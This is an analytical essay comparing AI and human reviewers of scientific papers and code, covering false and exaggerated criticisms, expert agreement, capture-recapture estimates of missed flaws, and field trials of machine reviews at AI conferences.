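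Nobody knows how common each kind of error is in real papers. Litvak spread his errors evenly over his categories, but real errors are unlikely to be spread that way. Suppose a model catches 90% of statistical errors and 20% of omissions. It catches 55% overall if the two are equally common, but 34% if omissions are four times as common. Litvak considered estimating the real mix from the errors that models find, by assuming that a kind they catch 10% of the time is ten times as common as it appears. He concluded that this wouldn't work yet, because it fails for errors that no system catches.

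## Wrong and exaggerated criticisms by humans and by models

Most comments from Litvak's systems matched no planted error, and an author would have to read those too, whether or not they were right. A criticism can be bad in several ways. Suppose a reviewer objects to a paper about a three-month trial of a sleeping pill in 200 patients.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| False criticism: the flaw doesn't exist | "The paper doesn't say how many patients dropped out." (The supplement does.) |
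| Nitpick: the flaw exists but hardly matters | "The caption of Figure 3 has a typo." |
| Unsupported criticism: the flaw would matter, but the reviewer gives no reason to believe in it | "Others have shown this before." (The reviewer names no study.) |
| Unreasonable demand: the point is true, but specialists wouldn't expect the authors to deal with it | "The trial should have followed the patients for ten years." |

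Authors can answer a false criticism by pointing to the page that disproves it. An unreasonable demand is harder to answer because the shortcoming it identifies is real, and an editor from another field may not see why the demand is unreasonable. OpenAI's tests of CriticGPT counted false criticisms and nitpicks together, so the results don't show which were more common in its critiques.

### How experts rated the criticisms

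The 45 scientists in Kim and colleagues' study scored the significance of correct items from 0 to 2 and judged the evidence only for items that scored at least 1. After rating all the items for a paper, they chose its best and worst human reviews. The table gives averages across papers.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance of correct items | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
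| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three machine reviewers were correct less often than the top-rated human, but their correct items were more significant. GPT-5.2 also had a larger share of fully positive items than the top-rated human. Claude and Gemini had smaller leads on that measure, which could be due to chance. All three machines were correct more often than the lowest-rated human, but those leads could also be due to chance.

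The top-rated human reviewer is a demanding standard. The scientists picked the best of about three reviews after rating every item, so its 92.3% is probably partly due to luck. An average human reviewer would presumably score between 79% and 92%, as the models do.

The individual ratings show what was wrong with the bad items.

| Reviewer | Ratings | Not correct | Correct but not significant | Too little evidence | None of these |
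|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 1,139 | 6% | 15% | 6% | 73% |
| Lowest-rated human | 833 | 14% | 28% | 7% | 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | 442 | 13% | 7% | 2% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 475 | 15% | 7% | 2% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 460 | 17% | 6% | 6% | 71% |

Human reviewers' bad criticisms were more often nitpicks, while the models' were more often incorrect. This is partly because the models were instructed to report only significant problems.

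The language models' reviews contained about as many incorrect items as those of the top-rated human reviewer. The models averaged 0.5 to 0.7 incorrect items out of about four per review, while the top-rated human averaged 0.7 out of about ten. The lowest-rated human averaged 1.1 incorrect items per review.

A criticism marked "Not correct" may still describe a real flaw. The scientists had to choose that label if they had even slight doubt about the main point, or if the point was unclear. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 used a 2024 analysis to dispute the performance claims in a 2022 paper. The expert thought the criticism itself was fine but marked it incorrect because the authors couldn't have known about the later work.

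The scientists could also tell which items came from machines, because these had a fixed format and the survey called their writers "AI Reviewers". The scientists' general opinion of AI could therefore have affected their ratings.

### How far the experts agreed

For 27 of the papers, a second scientist rated the same 908 items. The two agreed on correctness for 85.8% of the items, on evidence for 88.0% and on significance for 59.9%.

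The agreement on correctness is less impressive than it looks. Two people who each call 90% of items correct at random will agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance-level agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Kappa for correctness was 0.12 for human items and 0.47 for machine items. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1 because kappa can be low when almost all ratings fall into one category. AC1 for correctness was 0.82, largely because the scientists agreed that most items were correct. Kappa better reflects whether they agreed on the incorrect ones.

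If both scientists rejected the same share of items, these figures imply the following:

| Items by | Rejected by each scientist | Rejected by both | Rejections that the other scientist shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | about 10% | about 2% | one in five |
| Machines | about 14% | about 7% | just over half |

Experts mostly disagreed about which human criticisms were false, but agreed on many of the machines' false criticisms. If a criticism counts as false only when both experts reject it, the gap between humans and machines is proportionally wider than in the averages. This estimate is rough because it comes from only about 11 human items and 25 machine items.

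Random disagreement between raters mostly averages out over hundreds of items, so it doesn't undermine the main comparison with the top-rated human. It matters more for small differences, such as those in correctness between the three machines. The machines consistently lead in significance, but the experts agreed less about significance than about anything else they rated.

Having a model rate the criticisms instead of experts doesn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists on correctness 87.9% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other, but a model that called every item correct would have agreed with them about 89% of the time. In PeerReview Bench, where a model does the rating, 88.9% of GPT-5.2's items were rated fully positive, compared with 60.0% when scientists did the rating. The benchmark used new reviews, but that is unlikely to explain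 such a large gap. GPT-5.4's score of 93.8% on the benchmark is therefore weak evidence that newer models rarely make false criticisms.

### Demands that ignore a field's norms

The rating form had no category for unreasonable demands, so an item could be rated correct, significant and well supported even if it asked for something no specialist would expect. The scientists described such demands in optional comments. Kim and colleagues sorted 392 comments about the machine reviews into 260 on weaknesses and 132 on strengths.

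| Weakness | Comments |
|---|---|
| Ignores the norms of the field | 54 |
| Makes excessive or out-of-scope demands | 46 |
| Says something is missing when the paper contains it | 37 |
| Repeats what the other machine reviewers said | 28 |
| Is vague or wordy, or doesn't say what to change | 24 |
| Nitpicks | 16 |
| Misunderstands a technical term | 13 |
| Nine other weaknesses | 42 |

Because the comments were optional, these numbers show what bothered the scientists, which may differ from how often each fault occurred.

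One of the papers came from an experiment at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. The researchers counted particles by fitting a curve to their data, taking some of its parameters from simulations. GPT-5.2 objected that the paper didn't list these values or provide the full statistical model, so outsiders couldn't reproduce the result. The expert agreed that the information was missing but called the criticism irrelevant to this paper, because CERN keeps such information internally and doesn't expect authors to publish it, except in special cases.

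In another case, Claude Opus 4.5 criticized an ecology paper for making global projections from weak models, in which the main factors explained only 5% to 36% of the variation. The expert replied that explaining 36% is impressive in ecology. Claude's numbers were right, but it had judged them by the standards of subjects where models usually explain more of the variation.

Other demands were impractical. Claude criticised a study of psychiatric and neurological disorders for using maps of gene activity from healthy brains. The expert accepted the point but said the authors couldn't realistically fix it by changing their data. A more useful review would have asked them to discuss the limitation.

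The reviewing instructions may have encouraged such demands. They included the question of whether other researchers could reproduce the results from the paper, but not the caveat that the answer depends on the field. They also allowed a review with no items, but the shortest machine review had two.

A field's norms can be bad, though, and then an outsider may be right to object. About one of Gemini's criticisms, an expert wrote, "Unfortunately, still common for physics community." Another expert dismissed a concern about statistics because, in their view, machine-learning researchers no longer care much about statistical rigour. Kim and colleagues counted both comments as evidence that the machine lacked knowledge of the field's norms. An author can reasonably ignore such a criticism when revising a paper, but someone who wants to improve the field might find it valuable. So the count of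 54 probably includes some criticisms that were reasonable but unwelcome.

Kim and colleagues write in their introduction that ignoring field norms, overlooking content and being too harsh account for most of the incorrect items. In their detailed analysis, however, they write that criticisms which ignore field norms are usually correct but exaggerate the problem's importance. The detailed analysis fits the examples better.

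### Missing what the paper says

Claude Opus 4.5 turned a sound general point into a false criticism of the paper on air pollution in China. The climate models do underestimate fine particles in East Asia, but the paper's Equation 5 adjusts the projections to match measurements from 2012 to 2017.

A better criticism from Claude would have addressed whether the adjustment was good enough. Reviewing what appears to be the same paper, Gemini criticized the coarse resolution of the climate data, and an expert said that Equation 5 only partly solved that problem.

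The agents' limited memory, which Kim and colleagues blame for such errors, doesn't seem to explain every case. Gemini said that a paper on a powerful MRI scanner didn't describe its imaging methods. The methods section began with that description but gave it no subheading, which the expert thought had caused the confusion. If so, a larger memory wouldn't have prevented the error.

Sometimes a reviewer criticises a paper for omitting something it partly includes. GPT-5.2 criticised a paper for testing a tool for finding genetic variants on data similar to the tool's training data. The expert considered this valid but less serious than it sounded, because the paper also included tests on other organisms.

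### What the experts praised

The same scientists praised the machines for checks that take a lot of time or technical knowledge.

| Strength | Comments |
|---|---|
| Statistical and methodological rigour | 45 |
| Reading the submitted code | 28 |
| Specialised technical knowledge | 27 |
| Finding inconsistencies between sections | 15 |
| Finding problems with reproducing the work | 10 |
| Seeing the big picture | 7 |

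GPT-5.2 combined the first two strengths in reviewing a paper on predicting which proteins interact. The paper reported gains of about 8% to 13% over the best earlier method. Researchers normally choose the best version of a model using one set of data, then test it on another. GPT-5.2 found that the paper's code used the test data for both steps, which can make the results look better than they are. The expert confirmed this and pointed out that the code stored the test score under the name `best_valid_f1`, as if it came from separate validation data.

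The models' strengths included specialised knowledge, and their most common weakness was ignorance of field norms. Both can be true because a model can learn from textbooks and papers how a method should work, but researchers seldom write down which departures their colleagues accept.

### Human reviewers' own errors

Du, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers*, studied bad criticism by humans in more detail. They collected 380 human reviews of 100 language-processing papers submitted to ICLR or NeurIPS between 2020 and 2023. For 20 of the papers, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3 Opus each wrote a review too. Forty researchers then checked each sentence of the reviews and marked it deficient if it was wrong, unsupported, unconstructive or overly subjective. The resulting dataset is called ReviewCritique.

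They marked 6.3% of the sentences in human reviews and 14.0% of those in model reviews as deficient. At least one deficient sentence appeared in 72% of the human reviews and in all 60 model reviews. The table shows some error types as rates per 100 reviews.

| Error | Humans | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstands the paper | 43 | 37 |
| Overlooks something the paper states | 37 | 22 |
| Shows a lack of expertise | 34 | 25 |
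| Says something is missing without saying clearly what | 17 | 27 |
| Questions the paper's novelty without citing earlier work | 7 | 8 |
| Asks for work outside the paper's scope | 8 | 113 |
| Makes a statement that nothing in the paper supports | 1 | 28 |

Human reviewers overlooked statements in the paper more often than the models did. This conflicts with Kim and colleagues' conclusion that humans rarely lose track of a paper's content the way machines do. Their list of weaknesses can't support that conclusion, because it includes only comments about machine reviews. Human reviewers may well have the same problem, particularly if they read in a hurry.

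The models of 2024 also had fewer chances to misread a paper because, as Du and colleagues point out, their criticisms were often general enough to fit almost any paper in the field. The agents of 2025 quoted specific passages and code, which made their criticisms more useful but also easier to get wrong. Excessive demands were already the models' most common fault in 2024, and in Kim and colleagues' study they ranked second to missing the field's norms.

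Human reviews also had a higher share of deficient sentences for rejected papers (7.4%) than for accepted ones (5.3%). Du and colleagues suggest that reviewers who want to reject a paper collect extra weaknesses to justify their decision. Reviewers may also have rejected some papers because they misunderstood them. In the models' reviews, the share was higher for accepted papers (17.7%) than for rejected ones (10.1%). The models criticised good and bad papers in much the same way, so more of their criticisms of the good ones were wrong.

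Kim and colleagues' ratings suggest that weak human reviews are still common, even at prestigious journals. The scientists considered 42% of the items from the lowest-rated human reviewers incorrect or insignificant, about twice the share for any model.

An overall impression of a review may not reveal wrong or exaggerated criticisms. In *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, Alahdab, Franco and colleagues had an editor score 25 model reviews and ten human reviews of five submissions to the *BMJ*. The models averaged 4.12 out of 5 for identifying strengths and weaknesses, and the humans averaged 2.70. These preliminary scores come from one editor and measure the overall quality of a review, not whether each criticism is true.

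### Whether humans and machines make the same false criticisms

If humans and machines make the same false criticisms, an editor can't treat their agreement as confirmation. Kim and colleagues' results offer some indirect evidence on this, because the scientists rejected machine criticisms at similar rates whether or not a human had made a matching one. The table combines those rates with the share of machine criticisms that had a human match.

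| Of 100 machine items | Matched by a human | Not matched | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62 | 21 | 75% |
| Not correct | 12 | 5 | 71% |

Most of the machines' incorrect criticisms were matched to human ones, but the matching isn't reliable enough to show that human reviewers had really made them too. At GPT-5.4's false-match rate of 3.2% per pair, a machine item with no real match among a typical paper's 26 human items would still have a 1 − 0.968²⁶ = 57% chance of appearing matched, if the mistakes were independent. The experts also often disagreed about which items were incorrect, so a human and a machine who made the same "incorrect" criticism may sometimes have been right.

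Kim and colleagues' data would allow a better test, since the scientists also rated the human reviewers' items. For each matched pair, one could check whether the same scientist rejected both items, then verify the match by hand.

Their comments do include a case where a human and a model both exaggerated a criticism. In a study of how new species invade communities of bacteria, the researchers kept adding the invading species throughout the experiment. GPT-5.2 objected that the invader's success might be due to this. The expert found the objection too harsh, since the researchers hadn't claimed that their result was universal, and compared it to the second human reviewer's criticism. The expert said much the same about one of Gemini's items on that paper. Kim and colleagues add that the human had judged the severity better, but the expert didn't say so in the comment.

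Human and model reviewers are probably more likely to share some false criticisms than others. If a paper describes its methods in an unexpected place, a hurried human and a model could both conclude that the description is missing. A human specialist is less likely than a model to demand data that everyone in the field knows the authors can't release.

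## What a combined human and machine review catches

A second reviewer adds only the flaws that the first one missed. The people who use the reviews also have to read the extra comments and discard the false ones, so a small gain may not be worth the work.

### Why three machines cover less than expected

Kim and colleagues found that, on *Nature*-family papers, one machine reviewer covers 26.9% of a human reviewer's items and three together cover 46.3%. If the machines were independent, three would cover 61% and two would cover 47% (1 − 0.731²), so the three cover about as much as two independent reviewers would. The models may be similar enough to raise the same points, and some human items may be harder for all of them, for example because they depend on knowledge that isn't in the files.

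Difficulty alone could produce these numbers. Suppose machines never raise 48% of the items that humans raised, and each machine independently raises 51% of the rest. One machine then covers 0.52 × 0.51 = 27% of the items, and three cover 0.52 × (1 − 0.49³) = 46%. A fourth would raise coverage to 49%, and adding more machines could never raise it past 52%. But if all the items are equally hard and the shortfall comes only from resemblance between the machines, adding an equally good reviewer who is independent of the other three would raise coverage to 61%. The study can't separate the two causes, although the heavy repetition between machines suggests that resemblance matters.

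A machine may add more if it has different information. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 357 errors in 30 preprints and tested 12 machine reviewers. One of these, the team's own system Skepthical, has to fetch and read the works a paper cites. It caught 46.7% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics papers, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. A coding agent could also have fetched the cited papers but never did. Skepthical had no such lead in machine learning, where the models seem to have learned the literature better.

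Skepthical also combines models from three companies, but this may not have helped much overall. It caught 70.6% of all the astrophysics errors, while GPT-5.5 caught 68.9% in a single pass with a concise version of the same instructions. Yang and colleagues also found little benefit from extra agents in code review. Using several agents improved bug detection by 4.7% at 5.55 times the cost, while prompting one agent to explore the code more improved it by up to 5.8% at 1.1 times the cost. Pooling can still help when the systems differ enough. Litvak's systems together caught 93 planted errors, while the best one alone caught 71.

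### Adding a machine or replacing a person

If an editor replaced three human reviewers with three machines, the authors would lose about 54% of each human's criticisms, including 41% of the fully positive ones. If the editor instead added a machine to the human panel, the authors would keep every human criticism and get about one new criticism per paper.

Kim and colleagues also consider replacing just one human reviewer with a machine. They conclude that this barely reduces the panel's diversity, because a human and a machine raise the same criticism only slightly more often than two humans do. But this measure doesn't account for how many criticisms each reviewer writes.

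We can roughly estimate the loss from their figures. A human review averages 8.8 criticisms. If each of the other two humans independently covers 25.8% of them, about 4.8 appear only in the departing reviewer's report. A machine would recover about 27% of those, so the authors would lose 3.5 criticisms and gain about one new criticism.

Many of the lost criticisms would be minor. About 40% of human criticisms are fully positive, and the machines cover those more often. Counting only fully positive criticisms, the authors lose about 1.2 and gain about 0.5. The real loss is probably larger, because human reviewers tend to share the obvious points, so more of the departing reviewer's other points are unique.

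### Estimating how many flaws nobody found

The overlap between the flaws two reviewers find can also help estimate how many both missed. The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Ecologists catch some fish, mark and release them, then catch a second batch and see what share is marked. Software engineers have long used it in inspections to estimate how many bugs remain in a program.

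Suppose two reviewers work separately. The first finds *n*₁ flaws, the second finds *n*₂, and they have *m* in common. If their findings are independent, the first reviewer should find the same share of the second's flaws as of all *N* flaws:

*m* / *n*₂ = *n*₁ / *N*, so *N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

If two reviewers each find 20 flaws and five are the same, the first found 25% of the second's flaws. The first reviewer's 20 flaws should then be about 25% of the total, which gives an estimate of 80. Together they found 20 + 20 − 5 = 35 flaws, so about 45 remain.

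The estimate depends heavily on independence. Each situation below should produce the same counts of 20, 20 and about five.

| Situation | True total | Unseen flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer has a 25% chance of finding any flaw | 80 | 45 |
| There are 25 flaws in the argument and 25 in the code. The human finds 16 of the first kind and four of the second, and the machine does the reverse | 50 | 15 |
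| Each reviewer has a 25% chance of finding any of 80 flaws, and neither can find another 40 | 120 | 85 |

When the reviewers specialise in different kinds of flaw, the estimate of the total number of flaws is too high, because they find few of the same flaws even when together they have found most of them. Shared blind spots make the estimate too low, because flaws that neither reviewer can find don't affect the counts. A human and a machine may well have both problems, and there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel out.

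False criticisms also distort the estimate. If five of each reviewer's 20 items are false and none of these are shared, the real counts are 15, 15 and five, and the estimate falls from 80 flaws to 45. If three of each reviewer's five false items are shared instead, the real counts are 15, 15 and two, and the estimate rises to about 112. Someone therefore has to check the items before using the formula. Even with perfect checking and independent reviewers, chance could easily produce anywhere from two to eight shared flaws in this example, which would give estimates from 200 down to 50.

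CRBugBench, Yang and colleagues' benchmark of real bugs, can be used to test the formula because it has a known total of 1,000 bugs. The original reviewers caught 500 of them and the best agent caught 719, with 398 caught by both. The formula gives a total of 500 × 719 / 398 = 903, which is only 10% too low. But it implies that both missed 82 bugs, when they actually missed 179. The estimates are too low because the agent was more likely to miss bugs that the reviewers had also missed.

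Capture-recapture can be much less accurate with two machines. The formula's estimate is one divided by the pair rate, *m* / (*n*₁ × *n*₂). For the *Nature*-family papers, this gives about 29 possible criticisms per paper from two humans, 20 from a human and a machine, and only five from two machines. The human reviewers of a typical paper wrote about 26 items between them, so five is too low. The machines had similar habits and the same instruction to report only their most important points. An editor who saw two of them agree might wrongly conclude that they had found nearly everything.

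### What happens when people read the machine's review first

Capture-recapture assumes that the reviewers work separately, but in practice a person may see the machine's comments before starting. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues tested the effect in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), a controlled trial with 29 experienced developers. They planted 48 issues in small Java and Python programs, including duplicated code, incorrect documentation and logic bugs. The developers wrote 72 reviews, a third from scratch, a third starting from a GPT-4 review, and a third starting from a list of all the planted issues, which the researchers falsely presented as machine-generated.

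| Starting point | Planted issues found (median) | All issues reported (mean) | Minutes spent (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 7.7 | 42 |
| GPT-4 review | 50% | 11.8 | 56 |
| Complete list | 100% | 9.6 | 57 |

GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average. If the developers had also found 50% independently, the combined reviews would have contained about 71%. In fact, developers who were given GPT-4's reviews did no better than developers working alone. The trial was small, and the statistical model that Tufano and colleagues fitted is consistent with a developer who would find half of the issues alone finding anywhere from about 33% to 66% with GPT-4's review. Some benefit is therefore possible, but even the top of that range is below 71%.

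Most of the potential gain disappeared because developers searched less on their own. They kept most of the issues GPT-4 raised and mainly commented on the lines it had flagged. On average, they added about 4.7 issues of their own, compared with the 7.7 that developers reported without help. People can also adopt a model's errors after reading its output.

The extra issues were mostly minor. Two other developers rated severity from 1 to 3, and the planted issues averaged 2.2, while the other issues GPT-4 raised averaged 1.6. In one comment, GPT-4 asked for more explanation of code that was already clear, yet it missed a bug that made a program convert numbers to base 8 instead of base 16. Developers starting from its reviews therefore reported more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones. In a survey described in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), 68.8% of developers noticed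 a minor improvement in code quality after their company introduced a review bot, but some worried that it missed critical issues.

The machine reviews didn't save time either. The differences in the table could be due to chance, but even developers given a complete and correct list had to read each comment and check it against the code.

Current agents find far more serious bugs than GPT-4 did, and the developers who received the complete list usually reported everything in it, so the same trial would probably show a gain today. But people might still concentrate on the lines a better machine flags. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critiques also caught only about as many planted bugs as CriticGPT did alone. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the machine's review only after the person has finished their own. This wouldn't save time, but it would keep the person's search independent.

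### Machine reviews at two conferences

The largest field test so far took place at AAAI-26, an artificial intelligence conference that reviewed papers in late 2025. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers added one clearly labelled machine review to each of 22,977 submissions. These reviews included no scores, replaced no human reviewers and cost less than $1 per paper. In a voluntary survey, committee members and authors judged what the machine reviews added.

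| Statement about the machine review | Respondents | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| It found concerns that a human would have had difficulty catching | Committee | 46.6% | 21.3% |
| It overlooked points that a human would probably have caught | Committee | 49.4% | 14.0% |
| It changed my evaluation or interpretation of the paper | Committee | 13.8% | 55.6% |
| It raised important points that the human reviews left out | Authors | 34.4% | 37.6% |

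The first two rows suggest that humans and machines complement each other, but they record opinions rather than counts of confirmed flaws. The third row suggests that most machine reviews had little effect on how committee members judged a paper. A new criticism can be correct without changing that judgment if the problem is easy to fix or the reviewer already wanted to reject the paper.

Only 575 of the survey's 5,834 responses came from authors rating a machine review, so the last row covers at most 2.5% of the papers. People with strong opinions may also have been more likely to respond.

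Combining several reviews into one can also lose findings. The AAAI system examined each paper in five stages, including one for correctness and one for significance, then merged the results. In a separate test with planted errors, the significance stage caught 53% of the errors it was meant to find, but the final review mentioned only 45% of them. For the other four kinds of error, the final review caught slightly more than the specialised stage.

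Before the ICML 2026 submission deadline, authors could send their papers to Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which gives separate feedback on each part of a paper. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* that about 4,500 papers received feedback and that a survey of authors drew 869 responses. Among respondents whose papers contained theory, 35.4% said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Among those with experimental results, 31% said it had prompted them to run new experiments.

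These results show what a machine can add to the authors' own checks, but human reviewers might have found the same gaps a few months later. The respondents are also a small, self-selected group. If none of the authors who didn't respond had such gaps, the share for theory papers would be closer to 7% than 35%.

A second account, *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026), includes a similar trial at STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science. There, 11.6% of 124 respondents reported such gaps, perhaps because theorists had written their proofs more carefully. The retrospective gives the share of ICML authors who found the feedback very or mostly helpful as 73.3%, while the later paper gives 90.7%, from fewer responses. Google researchers helped write both accounts.

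### The cost of checking

In the later paper, only 64.8% of the ICML respondents said the tool's feedback was mostly or entirely factual. The other authors presumably had to spend more time separating useful comments from false ones.

Running a model repeatedly to find more flaws can greatly increase the number of issues people have to check. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that lists ten possible issues per run and has a 10% chance of including a critical one. After ten runs, someone has to go through about 100 issues to find one critical error. To avoid this, their tool assigns different parts of the paper to different agents, removes duplicates and checks the results with a web search.

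When a machine is the second reviewer, people also spend time reading comments that repeat the first reviewer's. In Kim and colleagues' study, an editor would need to read about eight machine comments to find each fully positive one that no human had raised.

In code review, the number of comments developers must read for each extra bug caught also depends on how many changes contain a bug. Every pull request in CRBugBench contained a known bug. If only one in ten did, and the best agent still wrote about six comments on each pull request and caught 64% of the bugs that reviewers had missed, developers would read about 94 comments for each extra bug caught. Some of the other comments might also be useful.

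How often a machine reviewer is wrong also depends on the kind of flaw it reports. Zubeldia and colleagues had most of the systems review the original preprints, without planted errors, and checked the flaws they reported. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the reports were clearly false. But when the stronger systems reported mathematical errors, 30% of those reports were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% for general issues. Skepthical's own mathematics software helped determine which mathematical reports were false, so those rates are less certain than rates from a human check would be.

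If 67% of mathematical reports are in fact clearly false and each takes half an hour to check, a reviewer needs about an hour and a half to find one that isn't. A general issue, such as a contradiction between the abstract and the results, is usually quicker to check and far more likely to be real.
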